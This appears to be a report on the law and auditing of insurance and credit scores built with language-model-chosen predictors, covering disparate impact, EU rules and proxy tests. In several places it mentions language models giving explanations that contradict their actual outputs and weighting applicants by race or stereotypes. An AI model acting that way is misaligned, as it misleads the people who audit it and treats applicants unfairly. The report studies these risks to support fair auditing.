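The third step makes the biggest difference to the credit tier example. The ordinary standard would require the insurer only to show the link to losses, but New York would also require it to search for an alternative.

Recording which drivers live near the dangerous roads that cause the group's extra losses would make prices more accurate, but it would raise the gap between groups from 0.05 to the full 0.20. Members who live elsewhere would pay less, but the group as a whole would pay more. A less discriminatory alternative would have to be something else, such as a smaller credit factor combined with better information on how people drive.

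### Europe's unisex rule

European law bars insurers from charging men and women different premiums, even when the difference is actuarially justified. A 2004 directive on equal treatment of men and women allowed member states to permit different premiums if accurate data showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer organisation Test-Achats challenged this exception, and in 2011 the European Court of Justice struck it down. The court objected that the exception had no time limit and so could postpone equal treatment indefinitely. It did not find that sex was a bad predictor. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to offer men and women the same premiums and benefits under new contracts.

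The ruling left open whether insurers can use predictors that are correlated with sex. The European Commission's guidelines allow them if they are true risk factors. An insurer can charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more powerful cars on average, but it can't set car premiums by the driver's weight. Denuit and colleagues interpret the guidelines as banning predictors that are correlated with sex but have no effect on claims.

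Many occupations are mostly male or mostly female, so the insurer in the case above would need to show that occupation affects claims independently of sex. It could add sex to the model and check whether occupation still predicts losses, which is essentially Prince and Schwarcz's test. European insurers are unusually well placed to run this check. Denuit and colleagues note that sex generally still affects the internal estimates insurers use to monitor costs, although it can't affect the price a customer pays. A US insurer running the same check for race would often have to guess its customers' race first.

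### From a ranking to a lawful factor

The table applies each set of rules to credit tier and occupation in three situations: when the insurer has only the language model's ranking, when strong loss data later support it, and when the data are too limited to decide. "Settled" means the answer follows directly from the rule or from established practice. The other answers are inferences, mostly because the rules don't mention language models that suggest predictors.

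| Rule | Ranking alone | Strong loss data | Thin loss data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary state standard | Not enough (inference) | Enough (settled) | Probably not enough (inference) |
| California | Not enough (settled) | Not enough (settled) | Not enough (settled) |
| Missouri, if it adopts the proposal | Not enough (inference) | Probably enough (inference) | Probably not enough (inference) |
| Colorado | Not enough if it burdens a protected group (inference) | Enough if the burden is in proportion to losses (inference) | Unclear |
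| New York's letter | Not enough (inference) | Enough only after the three steps (settled) | Probably not enough (inference) |
| European guidelines on sex | Not enough if correlated with sex (inference) | Enough for a true risk factor (settled) | Probably not enough (inference) |

Under the ordinary standard, it doesn't matter where a factor came from if strong loss data support it. Analysts have always started with hunches, and a bad reason for testing a predictor doesn't invalidate the loss data. Starting with a ranking made without access to the data may even be better than searching every column. If none of the 40 predictors had any effect and the insurer tested them all at the usual 5% significance level, about two would pass by chance. If it tested only the two that the language model named, the expected number of chance passes would be 0.1.

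This depends on the insurer not counting the language model's suggestions as evidence. The couriers' weight was 0.18 with the language model's prior and zero without it. Filing 0.18 as the result of the firm's loss experience would misrepresent the model's suggestion as data. To check, a regulator would need to see the estimate without the prior.

Loss data also can't cure every legal problem with how a factor was chosen. If the language model's stated reason for choosing occupation was that a certain ethnic group does those jobs, and the insurer kept occupation for that reason, the insurer could face a claim of intentional discrimination. Anti-discrimination law governs that claim, and good loss data may not settle it.

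Thin data are the hardest case, and probably a common one, because insurers are most tempted to use an elicited prior when they have few claims. The couriers' weight had an uncertainty of 0.30, which corresponds to about 11 claims. A 95% interval around zero would run from a 44% discount to an 80% surcharge, so the records neither support nor contradict the language model's 20% surcharge. The insurer would need roughly 11 times as many couriers before a true effect of 20% would typically be two standard errors from zero.

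Actuaries have a long-established way to handle such groups, called credibility. In one traditional version, a group needs 1,082 claims for its own experience to count fully, which gives a 90% chance that the observed number of claims is within 5% of the expected number. With fewer claims, its experience gets the weight

Z = √(claims / 1,082)

For 11 claims, Z is about 0.10. The other 90% of the estimate has to come from another source, such as the average for all drivers or the published experience of other insurers, and the choice of that source determines almost the whole result. If it is the average for all drivers, the couriers pay no surcharge. If it is the language model, they pay a surcharge of 0.90 × 20% = 18%.

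An insurer could defend the language model as a source by citing the phrase "reasonably anticipated experience", which appears in both the actuarial standard and New York's letter. Insurers do sell new kinds of cover before they have any claims, so their actuaries have to rely on judgment. But the actuarial standard on credibility describes the outside source as sets of data that the actuary considers predictive, and a language model's answer is not a set of data that anyone can inspect. The insurer could also easily charge couriers the average price until it has more claims. Both points make the surcharge hard to justify, although neither rules it out.

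Whether couriers pay more may depend on whether the insurer or the regulator has to act first. Under prior approval, the insurer has to persuade the regulator before it can charge couriers more, and 11 claims are unlikely to be enough. Under use and file, couriers pay the surcharge until someone objects, and a regulator trying to show that it is unfair has only the same 11 claims as evidence.

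## Disparate impact law in lending, housing and hiring

Insurance regulators mostly compare a rating factor with costs, whereas disparate impact law starts with the burden on a protected group. If a neutral practice burdens that group more than others, the firm has to justify it, and may have to replace it even if it can. In the United States, the doctrine covers hiring and housing, including mortgages, but courts and regulators disagree about whether it covers other lending. No federal statute applies it to car insurance.

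### From Griggs to Inclusive Communities

Until 1965, Duke Power employed Black workers at a North Carolina power station only in its labour department, where the best-paid jobs paid less than the worst-paid jobs in the other departments. On the day Title VII of the Civil Rights Act made this illegal, the company began to require new employees in those departments to pass two general aptitude tests, on top of having a high-school diploma. In North Carolina, 34% of white men and 12% of Black men had finished high school.

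In *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against the company, although the lower courts had found no intent to discriminate. Duke Power had never studied whether the diploma or tests it required predicted job performance, and employees who had started without either were doing their jobs well. The Court held that an employer could keep a requirement that excluded more Black applicants only if the business needed it.

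Later rulings turned this into three steps, which Congress wrote into Title VII in 1991. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) adopted a similar test for housing in 2013:

1. The person suing shows that a specific practice causes disproportionate harm to a protected group.
2. The firm shows that the practice is justified. In hiring, it must be job-related and consistent with business necessity. In housing, it must be necessary for a substantial, legitimate and non-discriminatory interest.
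3. The person suing can still win by showing that a less discriminatory alternative would serve the same purpose.

Many claims fail because the plaintiff cannot identify a specific practice that caused the disparity. In *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project* (2015), a Dallas non-profit complained that Texas awarded tax credits for low-income housing mostly in Black inner-city areas and too rarely in white suburbs. The Supreme Court held by five votes to four that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate impact claims. But it required "robust causality", so a statistical gap is not enough unless the defendant's policy caused it. The case went back to the trial court, which dismissed it in 2016 because the non-profit had not shown that a specific practice caused the pattern.

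### How it differs from the neighbouring rules

Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, even without hostility. A lender that charges women more because its records show that they default more often is treating them differently because of their sex, and accurate records are generally no defence.

| | Disparate treatment | Disparate impact | Ordinary insurance rating standard |
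|---|---|---|---|
| What makes a practice unlawful | The firm acts because of a protected attribute | A neutral practice burdens a group without sufficient justification | Price differences don't match expected costs |
| Does intent matter? | Yes | No | No |
| Do good loss data excuse it? | Generally not | Only if no less harmful practice would do | Yes |

The three car insurance surcharges from earlier sections would fare differently if disparate impact law applied to them. The couriers' surcharge would fail at the justification step because couriers cost no more than other drivers. The credit tier and postcode surcharges would pass that step, and each case would then depend on whether someone could find an alternative. Recording mileage would not be an alternative to the postcode surcharge, because drivers in postcode A drive more and would still pay more on average.

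### Federal law in December 2026

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which made it federal policy to eliminate disparate impact liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible". The order objects that any difference in outcomes creates a "near insurmountable presumption of discrimination" (quoted in HUD 2026). The Inclusive Communities case does not fit this description well, since the non-profit had striking statistics and still lost at the first step. An executive order cannot repeal a statute or overturn a Supreme Court ruling, but agencies can change their own regulations and decide which cases to bring.

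The biggest completed change is in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans credit discrimination based on race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status and age, among other grounds. Since 1977, the rules implementing the Act (Regulation B) had stated that Congress intended an "effects test" like the one in Griggs. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now writes these rules, removed that statement in April 2026. The change took effect on 21 July (GAO, *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, 2026).

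Under the new text in the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the effects test does not apply. Neutral criteria remain illegal only if they work as proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging" people based on protected characteristics. The rule therefore lets a lender choose postcode because it predicts default, whatever the effect on Black borrowers, but not in order to avoid lending to them.

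The legal dispute is mostly about wording. The Fair Housing Act makes it illegal to "otherwise make unavailable" a home because of race, and the Supreme Court read those words as referring to effects. The lending statute only forbids creditors to "discriminate" on the listed grounds, which the CFPB reads as covering only disparate treatment. Opponents of this reading point out that in 2015 the Court also allowed disparate impact claims under another section of the Fair Housing Act, which also lacks words about effects. The CFPB replies that the Court barely explained that part of its ruling, and that the section can be read in light of nearby wording about effects, which the lending statute does not have.

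Opponents also note that courts must consider whether a violation was intentional when they set punitive damages, which implies that some violations are not. This is suggestive but not conclusive, because a lender can also break the statute's paperwork rules by accident. The committee reports from the 1970s clearly favour the opponents. In its report, the Senate committee named Griggs as a guide to applying the law. The CFPB gives such reports little weight compared with the statute's text.

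An agency cannot settle whether the statute allows disparate impact claims, because courts have interpreted statutes without deferring to agencies since *Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024). The Supreme Court has never ruled on disparate impact in lending. Commenters on the rule told the CFPB that one federal appeals court had accepted such claims and that two others had assumed without deciding that they were possible. A borrower can therefore still sue and argue that the rule misreads the statute. But the statute protects lenders that follow an official rule in good faith, even if a court later strikes the rule down, so borrowers may struggle to win damages for the period when the rule is in effect.

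In January 2026 HUD proposed to delete its three-step test for disparate impact in housing and leave the subject to the courts, but it does not appear to have issued a final rule by early December. Deleting the test would not end disparate impact claims, because the Supreme Court's 2015 ruling allowing them doesn't depend on it. *What HUD's Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* (Lehman, 2026) explains that courts would no longer have the agency's rules to guide them in deciding when claims succeed.

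Federal enforcement has mostly stopped. By spring 2026 the CFPB had told Congress that it was looking only for intentional discrimination (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission ended its disparate impact enforcement in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026). In December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations for programmes that receive federal money (National Apartment Association, *Federal Regulatory Changes Seek to Limit Disparate Impact Liability*).

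### What remains

| Decision | Basis for disparate impact claims | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring | Title VII, as amended in 1991 | Intact, because the test is in the statute |
| Housing and mortgages | Fair Housing Act and the 2015 ruling | Intact, though HUD has proposed deleting its own test |
| Credit cards, car loans, personal loans | Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The new rule rejects them, and courts may disagree |
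| Any of these under state law | State statutes and regulations | Unchanged by the federal rules, but varies by state |

On 29 October 2026, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the CFPB over the new lending rule in federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced the suit in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, and Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules* counts it as the second such case.

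States can act without waiting for the result. *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections* (Smith, 2026) reports that fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance in September 2026 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections in lending, housing and employment. The federal change also does not change state law, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB's Final Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Enforcement* (2026). A national lender would therefore save little by testing its scores only for intentional discrimination, since it would still need the other tests for mortgages and for several states.

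The closest example to a language model's choice of predictor is a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender, which the Massachusetts attorney general announced in July 2025. Earnest's underwriting model included the average default rate at the applicant's college among its predictors. The attorney general said that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely to be refused or to get worse terms, and that Earnest had not tested its models for such effects. The settlement required Earnest to test and oversee its models. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether the predictor was justified. A language model asked for predictors of student loan default could easily suggest the same one, since it sounds relevant and may in fact predict default.

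New Jersey has adopted its own disparate impact rule. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued to block it in September 2026, arguing that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB raised a similar concern about lending. If courts accept this argument, it could also weaken the search for less discriminatory alternatives.

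### The dispute over homeowners insurance

In 1992, in *NAACP v. American Family*, a federal appeals court in Chicago applied the Fair Housing Act to homeowners insurance, which the Act does not mention, reasoning "no insurance, no loan; no loan, no house". That case concerned deliberate refusal to serve Black neighbourhoods. Applying disparate impact to prices is more controversial, because insurers set prices by risk, which is often correlated with race.

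Insurers' main defence is the McCarran-Ferguson Act of 1945, which left insurance regulation mainly to the states. Under the Act, a general federal law cannot "invalidate, impair, or supersede" a state insurance law. Courts read this as barring federal claims that would conflict with a state's rules or disrupt its system of regulation. In *Saunders v. Farmers* (2008), a federal appeals court rejected a disparate impact challenge to home insurance prices in Missouri because judges would have had to second-guess rates that the state supervised. Three years later, in *Ojo v. Farmers*, the Texas Supreme Court found that Texas law allowed insurers to use credit scores despite a racially disparate impact, so the federal claim failed there too.

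The answer can therefore vary by state. HUD long preferred to consider insurers' objections case by case and explained its position in a 2016 notice. A 2020 rule would have addressed how disparate impact claims apply to state insurance laws, but a federal court in Massachusetts blocked it before it took effect, according to HUD.

*Huskey v. State Farm*, filed in Illinois in 2022, avoids part of this problem because it concerns the handling of insurance claims, not prices. Black homeowners allege that State Farm's automated screening subjects their claims to more checks and delays. Their lawyers cited a survey of about 800 customers, in which Black customers were 39% more likely to report having to send extra paperwork. In September 2023 the judge let their main Fair Housing Act claim proceed and dismissed others. The judge decided only whether the alleged conduct would break the law, not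 whether the software discriminates. Still, the case shows that people can sue over an algorithm without having seen how it works.

An insurer that used a language model to decide which claims to investigate would face a risk like State Farm's. If it used the model to suggest rating factors that a state then approved, the McCarran-Ferguson Act would probably give it a stronger defence.

### Indirect discrimination in the EU and the UK

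European law's equivalent of disparate impact is indirect discrimination. A neutral practice is unlawful if it puts a protected group at a particular disadvantage, unless it is an appropriate and necessary way of achieving a legitimate aim. UK law similarly requires the practice to be proportionate. The firm therefore has to show that no less discriminatory practice would achieve its aim, whereas in the United States the plaintiff has to prove that such an alternative exists.

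UK claimants also don't have to explain why a practice harms their group. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), minority and older civil servants failed a promotion test more often than other candidates, and nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that they could still bring a claim, which should help people challenge scores that nobody can fully explain. But Zuiderveen Borgesius points out that most discrimination laws don't cover new categories that are unrelated to any protected characteristic. If couriers were a typical cross-section of the population, an unjustified surcharge on them would be unfair but probably not indirect discrimination.

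### One predictor through the three steps

Suppose a US mortgage lender gives a language model 40 column names and asks for the ten best predictors of default. The model picks occupation, among others, and explains that couriers and cleaners have unstable incomes. The lender fits a score to its repayment records using these ten. A rejected courier sues, and an expert compares the score with two others. Half the applicants belong to a minority, and each score approves 70% of all applicants. The figures are invented:

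| Score | Minority applicants approved | White applicants approved | Gap | Approved loans that default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The language model's ten predictors | 63% | 77% | 14 points | 3.0% |
| The same without occupation | 67% | 73% | 6 points | 3.3% |
| Ten predictors that LASSO picks from the records | 66% | 74% | 8 points | 3.0% |

The courier must first name a specific practice, and the easiest one to name is the use of occupation as a predictor. Removing occupation from the score narrows the gap by eight points, which is direct evidence of causation. If the courier instead challenges the language model's whole selection of predictors, the harm depends on what the lender would have done otherwise. The harm is six points compared with LASSO's selection, but the lender could reply that a human analyst would have picked occupation too.

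The prompt is the weakest candidate for the policy being challenged, because the lender sent it once and it affected applicants only through the resulting score. If the lender instead pasted every application into the same prompt and asked for a decision, the prompt would work much more like a company policy, and there would be no separate predictors to examine. In hiring, Title VII treats a process as one practice when its parts can't be separated. The Fair Housing Act has no such provision, although courts often borrow from employment law.

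The choice of which practice to challenge also affects what the lender has to justify. A lender defending the whole score can point to its overall accuracy, which may hide an unnecessary predictor. If the challenge is only to the use of occupation, the lender has to justify using that predictor.

### Whether the model's reasons can show necessity

The lender's best evidence at the justification step is that including occupation in the score lowers the default rate on approved loans from 3.3% to 3.0%. The language model's explanation adds very little. Duke Power's vice president said that aptitude tests would generally improve the workforce, but the Supreme Court rejected this justification because nobody had checked whether it was true. A plausible explanation about unstable incomes is also untested, and it may not even match what the model did, as the coding experiments by Bui and colleagues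 showed.

The written reason could help the courier. If occupation matters because some incomes are unstable, the lender could instead measure how much each applicant's income varies from month to month. Couriers with steady earnings would no longer lose points for their job title. The courier's expert would have to test whether this would shrink the gap between groups.

Under Regulation B, a lender may use age as a predictor in a statistical credit score only if the scoring system is empirically derived and statistically sound. The lender must validate the system on its own data when that data is available, and may not score older people lower because of their age. The CFPB classes a system that is not empirically derived and statistically sound as "judgmental" and allows a much narrower use of age in it. A score with weights taken straight from a language model would probably count as judgmental,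 although the rule does not mention language models.

### Whether an equally accurate score is an alternative

The courier has a strong case at the third step because LASSO's selection has the same default rate as the language model's and a gap of eight points instead of 14. *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (Sharma, 2026), a paper by an employee of the lending company Upstart, describes a common defence that a lender need not adopt an alternative that fails its business objective, for example because it is less accurate. This defence could work against the score without occupation, which lets through more defaults, but not against an alternative that predicts equally well.

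Different sets of predictors can probably produce equally accurate scores in many cases, since the predictors GPT-3 and GPT-4 chose often matched LASSO's accuracy in the experiments described earlier. No one knows how often switching from one set to another would narrow the gap between groups.

The lender could still question whether the two scores are equally accurate. With 2,000 applicants and 1,400 approved loans, a 3% default rate means 42 defaults, and chance alone commonly moves that number by six or seven, or about half a percentage point. Data on this scale can't establish either that the scores are equally accurate or that occupation provides a 0.3-point benefit. A small sample therefore makes it harder for the lender to prove its case at the justification step and for the courier to do so at the alternative step. With 100,000 approved loans, chance would move the rate by only about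 0.05 points.

The lender also has no repayment records for people it rejected. It would approve some of them using LASSO's score, so its default rate under that score is partly a guess.

The lender might also object that switching scores to help a minority is itself disparate treatment. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled against the city of New Haven for throwing out a promotion exam after white firefighters had done better on it. But the Court distinguished this from designing a fair test beforehand. LASSO chose its predictors from repayment records without using race, and a lender that compared several scores before using any of them would not be taking a loan away from anyone. Looking for alternatives at that stage seems safer, although the New Jersey lawsuit may test the limits of the Court's distinction.

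### When the model's reasoning names race

Suppose the language model's reasoning contained the sentence "couriers are often immigrants, who default more". Whether this creates disparate treatment depends mainly on what the lender did with it. If an employee read the sentence and kept occupation as a predictor for that reason, the lender acted because of national origin. The new Regulation B would also cover this case, because the lender would have chosen a proxy in order to disadvantage a group.

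If nobody read the model's reasoning, the lender's intent is harder to prove. A language model is not a legal person, and Regulation B does not address whether aims expressed in a software's output count as the lender's. A court could compare the lender to an employer whose manager relied on a biased colleague's advice, though this comparison is untested. Leaving the reasoning unread would still be a poor strategy, because the courier's lawyers could request it and disparate impact claims don't require intent.

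The legal position is clearer when a language model scores applicants directly. If the application states race and the model lowers the score because of it, the lender is treating people differently by race, even if no employee intended it. The model's stated reasoning would be useful evidence, but changing the recorded race and rerunning the application would show the effect more reliably, because a model's output can contradict its reasoning, as Sun and colleagues found.

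A model's output can also mention race without the model treating any applicant worse, as when it rejects postcode as a predictor because "it may act as a proxy for race". A lender that searched its logs for the word "race" would find both this sentence and the one about immigrants, and would have to read them to tell them apart.

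## How to test a score for associations the language model brought in

An insurer that finds a gap in premiums between groups can't tell from the finished formula how much of the gap came from the language model, because a single weight can combine a pattern in the claims records with an association learned from text. To separate the two, an auditor has to change or remove the language model's contribution and see how the score changes. The table lists the available tests in a workable order.

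| Step | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Keep prompts, answers and model version | What the language model contributed | Whether the contribution was justified |
| Remove or swap predictor names | How far an answer depends on what a name means | Whether that meaning is knowledge of risk or a stereotype |
| Re-encode ordered fields | Whether the model treats a higher level as worse | How much weight the field deserves |
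| Screen predictors for group links | Which predictors could reveal group membership | Whether the score uses that information |
| Refit the score four ways | How much of the gap the language model added | An association that the model and the records share |
| Compare outcomes between groups | Who pays more, and by how much | Why they pay more |

### Records, names and codes

The firm should save every prompt, the full answer, the exact model version and the settings that control randomness, because small details matter. Zou and Liu published all of theirs, so anyone can rerun the analysis without access to the models. Wu and Xiao found that the software they used for Claude Sonnet 4.5 added a system message (a standing instruction sent along with the prompt) that their public code does not reproduce. With one DeepSeek model, reliance on proxies was about six points lower when they averaged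 twenty randomly varying answers per prompt than when they took a single answer with the randomness turned off.

If the language model wrote code, the record should list the columns it chose. Bui and colleagues call choosing sensitive columns or their proxies "covert" discrimination, because the code contains no explicit rule about a group for a reviewer to find.

The next step is to ask the same questions again without the predictors' names. Zou and Liu's models gave almost no information when the names were removed. The auditor has to remove the descriptions too. When Zou and Liu hid the column names in their New York housing data but attached the descriptions to the wrong columns, the answers followed the descriptions in all 20 shuffles. Adding examples from the firm's records may not stop a name from influencing the answers. *Variable names provide priors* (2026) gave models 20 examples,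 some of which contradicted what the names implied. In a task about soil strength, Claude Opus 4.5's answers followed the names no matter how many of the examples contradicted them.

An auditor can learn more by replacing one name than by removing them all. For example, a language model suggested a weight of 0.20 for couriers. The auditor could replace the word "courier" with a description of the driving, such as 25,000 miles a year in city traffic, and ask again. If the weight fell to 0.05, most of the original weight would have come from something other than the driving described. That could be a stereotype, or a relevant fact that the description left out, such as night work.

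An auditor can use re-encoding when the language model receives people's actual values, as when it scores them directly. The auditor replaces ordered levels with arbitrary codes and checks whether the model relies on the field less. This takes little effort, but a drop in reliance is hard to interpret if the order of the levels is informative. Wu and Xiao used fields that predicted nothing, whereas a credit tier does predict claims, and the codes hide that information too. The auditor therefore needs a reference, such as a regression fitted to the same categories.

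The test also has to use the real list of fields. In a separate experiment with Sonnet, Wu and Xiao found that an audit with no proxies in the prompt understated the effect by about 14 points, and an audit with different field names understated it by about 8. Increasing the number of fields from six to eighteen raised reliance on proxies from 15.7 to 23.2 points when the other fields carried distinct information, but lowered it from 12.1 to −1.5 points when they overlapped.

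### Screening predictors for group information

In November 2026 Sharma proposed a test of a predictor's "proxy capacity", meaning how well it reveals membership of a protected group. Lenders often check the overall correlation, which can miss a revealing value that few people have. Sharma's test looks for the most revealing value. For each category, or each tenth of the people when ranked by a numeric predictor, the auditor calculates the share who belong to the group. The test counts the predictor as a proxy if the highest share reaches a threshold T:

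T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

Here π is the group's share of everyone in the data, and B, the Bayes factor, is the multiple by which the odds of membership must rise to reach the threshold T. With B = 19, the threshold is 95% for a group that makes up half the population, 83% for a group of 20% and 37% for a group of 3%. A fixed threshold of 95% would require far stronger evidence for small groups than for large ones. The auditor compares the lower end of a confidence interval with T to avoid flagging clusters that arose by chance.

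Sharma first tried the test on 10,000 simulated people, 20% of whom belonged to the group. In one version, the group made up about 91% of the people in one tenth of the predictor's range, near the middle, and 12% of the people everywhere else. The correlation between predictor and group was 0.02, which would reassure most reviewers, but the test returned 0.86, above the threshold of 0.83.

On a standard set of US census records, the method flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. A test that changes only a person's recorded sex would miss these values. The method also flagged work as a private household servant (94% women) and several countries of birth, including Jamaica (92% Black). Mutual information, a common measure of overall association, did worse at finding such values. For Asian Americans, it ranked birth in the United States above birth in China, India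 or Vietnam.

The result depends heavily on B. Suppose a minority makes up 20% of an insurer's customers and 60% of its couriers. Learning that a customer is a courier then raises the odds that they belong to the minority from 0.25 to 1.5, a factor of six. Occupation passes if B is 19 and fails if B is 3. Sharma lets the firm choose B and suggests using predictors that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points. That would make the test consistent, but no stricter than current practice.

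The test also checks predictors one at a time, so it can pass several that together reveal the group. Because it doesn't use losses or the score's weights, it can't show whether the score exploits the link or whether a language model had anything to do with it. This audit uses the test to shorten the list of predictors that need closer attention.

### Adjusting a predictor instead of dropping it

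A firm that finds a proxy usually drops it and loses some accuracy. Sharma suggests changing its values instead:

adjusted value = original value + g(the person's other predictors)

A small neural network or a set of decision trees learns the correction g by minimising

(highest group share in any region)² + λ × average squared correction

The first term uses a smoothed version of the test so that the learning algorithm can improve it in small steps. A larger λ keeps the corrections smaller but removes less of the group information. The firm needs group membership to learn g, but not to score new applicants.

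The main trial used 2018 census data from California to predict whether people earned more than $50,000. With B set at 3, education counted as a proxy for the census category "some other race alone". People in that category made up 11.7% of the sample but at least 29% of those without a high-school diploma, just above the 28% threshold. The table shows the results with the neural network. The last column gives the gain in AUROC (the measure of ranking accuracy used earlier) compared with dropping education altogether.

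| Version of education | Highest group share | Bayes factor | Gain in AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 29.4% | 3.2 | 0.0102 |
| Random noise added | 25.6% | 2.6 | 0.0011 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.2 | 24.0% | 2.4 | 0.0091 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.05 | 16.1% | 1.5 | 0.0079 |
| Adjusted, λ = 0.001 | 14.0% | 1.2 | 0.0052 |
| Dropped | 11.4% | 1.0 | 0 |

At λ = 0.05, education kept about three-quarters of its predictive value but lost most of its group information. Random noise destroyed the predictive value much faster. In simulations with strongly predictive proxies, the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of the gain.

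These results need some caution. With B at 19, as in the other trials, the threshold would have been 72% and education would have passed without any adjustment. More seriously, g depends only on predictors that the score also receives, so a flexible enough model could learn g, subtract it and recover the original education level. The test would not detect this because it examines only the adjusted column. Sharma does not report the gap between groups in the final predictions, so the trial doesn't show that adjustment made them more equal. Sharma's employer, Upstart, paid for the research and has patents pending on the methods.

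### The four-way refit

The most direct way to measure the language model's effect is to rebuild the score with and without each of its contributions. Suppose a car insurer used a language model both to choose the predictors and to supply priors for their weights. An auditor fits four scores to the same drivers. Two use predictors that LASSO selects from the claims records, and two use the language model's predictors. Within each pair, one score's weights come from the data alone, and the other's come from the data combined with the language model's priors. The table shows the gap in average premium between drivers from a minority group and other drivers, along with the AUROC on drivers not used in the fitting. The figures are invented.

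| | Weights from data alone | Weights with elicited prior |
|---|---|---|
| Data choose the predictors | 6% gap, AUROC 0.640 | 8% gap, AUROC 0.640 |
| Language model chooses | 9% gap, AUROC 0.646 | 12% gap, AUROC 0.645 |

The gap of 12% then divides as follows:

- Records alone: 6 points
- Selection: 9 − 6 = 3 points
- Weights: 8 − 6 = 2 points
- Interaction: 12 − 6 − 3 − 2 = 1 point

The interaction is the combined effect of the two contributions beyond the sum of their separate effects. It could arise if the language model chose occupation and LASSO didn't, because a prior that puts a surcharge on couriers has no effect on a score without an occupation column. Premium formulas multiply their factors, which can create a small interaction by itself, but here that would bring the gap only to 11.1%.

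With the language model's predictors, the prior widens the gap from 9% to 12% without improving accuracy, so removing it is an easy decision. The language model's choice of predictors also adds three points to the gap, but it raises the AUROC by 0.006, so the decision is harder. If 2,500 of 50,000 test drivers made a claim, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.006. The difference between two AUROCs usually has a smaller error because both scores rank the same drivers, and the auditor can estimate that error by resampling the drivers. If the gain appears real, the auditor could replace the language model's predictors one at a time to see whether one of them causes most of the gap.

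For a fair comparison, the scores must differ only in what the language model contributed. Both selections should have the same number of predictors, and LASSO must choose its predictors using only the training drivers' data, or its accuracy will look better than it is. Any prior centred on zero pulls weights towards zero, which usually shrinks gaps too. The "data alone" scores should use a neutral prior as wide as the language model's, so that the guesses are the only difference.

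Zou and Liu ran a similar comparison for accuracy, testing the language model's guesses against zeros under each of three ways of setting the width. Using the guesses was significantly more accurate on three of the four datasets when the width was fixed in advance, on two when the data determined a single width, and on one when the data determined a separate width for each predictor. An auditor who tried only one way of setting the width could therefore reach the wrong conclusion about the guesses.

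The interaction is the least certain figure because it combines four estimated gaps. If each gap had an independent error of half a point, the interaction would have an error of a full point, as large as the interaction. Using the same drivers in every fit reduces this error, but the auditor should still report a range.

The six points in the first cell could be unfair, since they may include a proxy effect like that of credit tier in the earlier example. If the language model and the records contain the same association, the refit attributes it to the records. The test can't be used when a language model scores applicants directly, because there are no separate predictors or weights to exchange.

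### When nobody recorded race

The refit and the comparison of outcomes both require knowing who belongs to each group, and US insurers usually don't record race. The common substitute is to infer it from surname and address, a method called Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding:

P(race | surname, area) = P(race | surname) × P(area | race) / (the same product summed over all races)

Suppose half the people with a certain surname are Black and half are white. If the customer's area is home to 0.3% of the state's Black residents and 0.1% of its white residents, the probability that the customer is Black is

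0.5 × 0.003 / (0.5 × 0.003 + 0.5 × 0.001) = 75%

Colorado's 2023 draft test would have used a newer version that adds first names. Both versions assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, but this assumption fails when relatives live near one another.

In *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (March 2026), Xin, Hooker and Huang measured how much this can distort an audit. They took 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had reported their race and inferred it again from their names and postcodes. They assigned each voter the average monthly car insurance premium for someone of the same age, sex and postcode, then measured how much more each group paid than white voters. The controls in the last two columns are age, sex, and the area's income, poverty and unemployment.

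| Group | Reported race | Inferred race | Reported, with controls | Inferred, with controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $2.66 | $3.42 | $1.74 | $2.27 |
| Hispanic | $3.55 | $3.32 | $1.08 | $1.14 |
| Asian | $2.04 | $1.77 | $1.18 | $1.18 |

Inferred race overstated the gap for Black voters by 29% without controls and 31% with them. For Hispanic and Asian voters, it understated the gap without controls and gave a nearly correct estimate with them. These errors occurred even though the method labelled 81% of voters correctly.

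Wrong labels alone make the measured premium gap smaller, though a second effect works in the opposite direction. Of the voters the method labelled Black, 74% had reported being Black and 22% white, and the method labelled about a third of all Black voters white. If these errors were unrelated to premiums within each group, voters labelled Black would pay $2.08 more than actual white voters, and voters labelled white would pay $0.37 more. The gap between the labels would then be $1.71, which is 36% smaller than the actual gap.

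But the errors are related to premiums, because both depend on where people live. A Black voter is more likely to be labelled white in a mostly white area, and a white voter to be labelled Black in a mostly Black area. If premiums are also higher in mostly Black areas, the labels partly sort people by local premiums. Xin and colleagues found that mislabelling was more common the more an area's racial mix differed from the state's. After accounting for racial mix, income, poverty and unemployment, they found that the remaining errors were still related to premiums. An auditor who corrected for the wrong labels as if they were random would move the estimate for Black voters from $3.42 to more than $5, further from the true $2.66.

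The size of the overstatement may be different for a real insurer. These premiums came from a website that prices a standard driver with good credit and no claims, so they varied only with postcode, age and sex. Actual premiums depend on much more than address, which would probably weaken the second effect. Xin and colleagues also cite mortgage studies that found errors in both directions.

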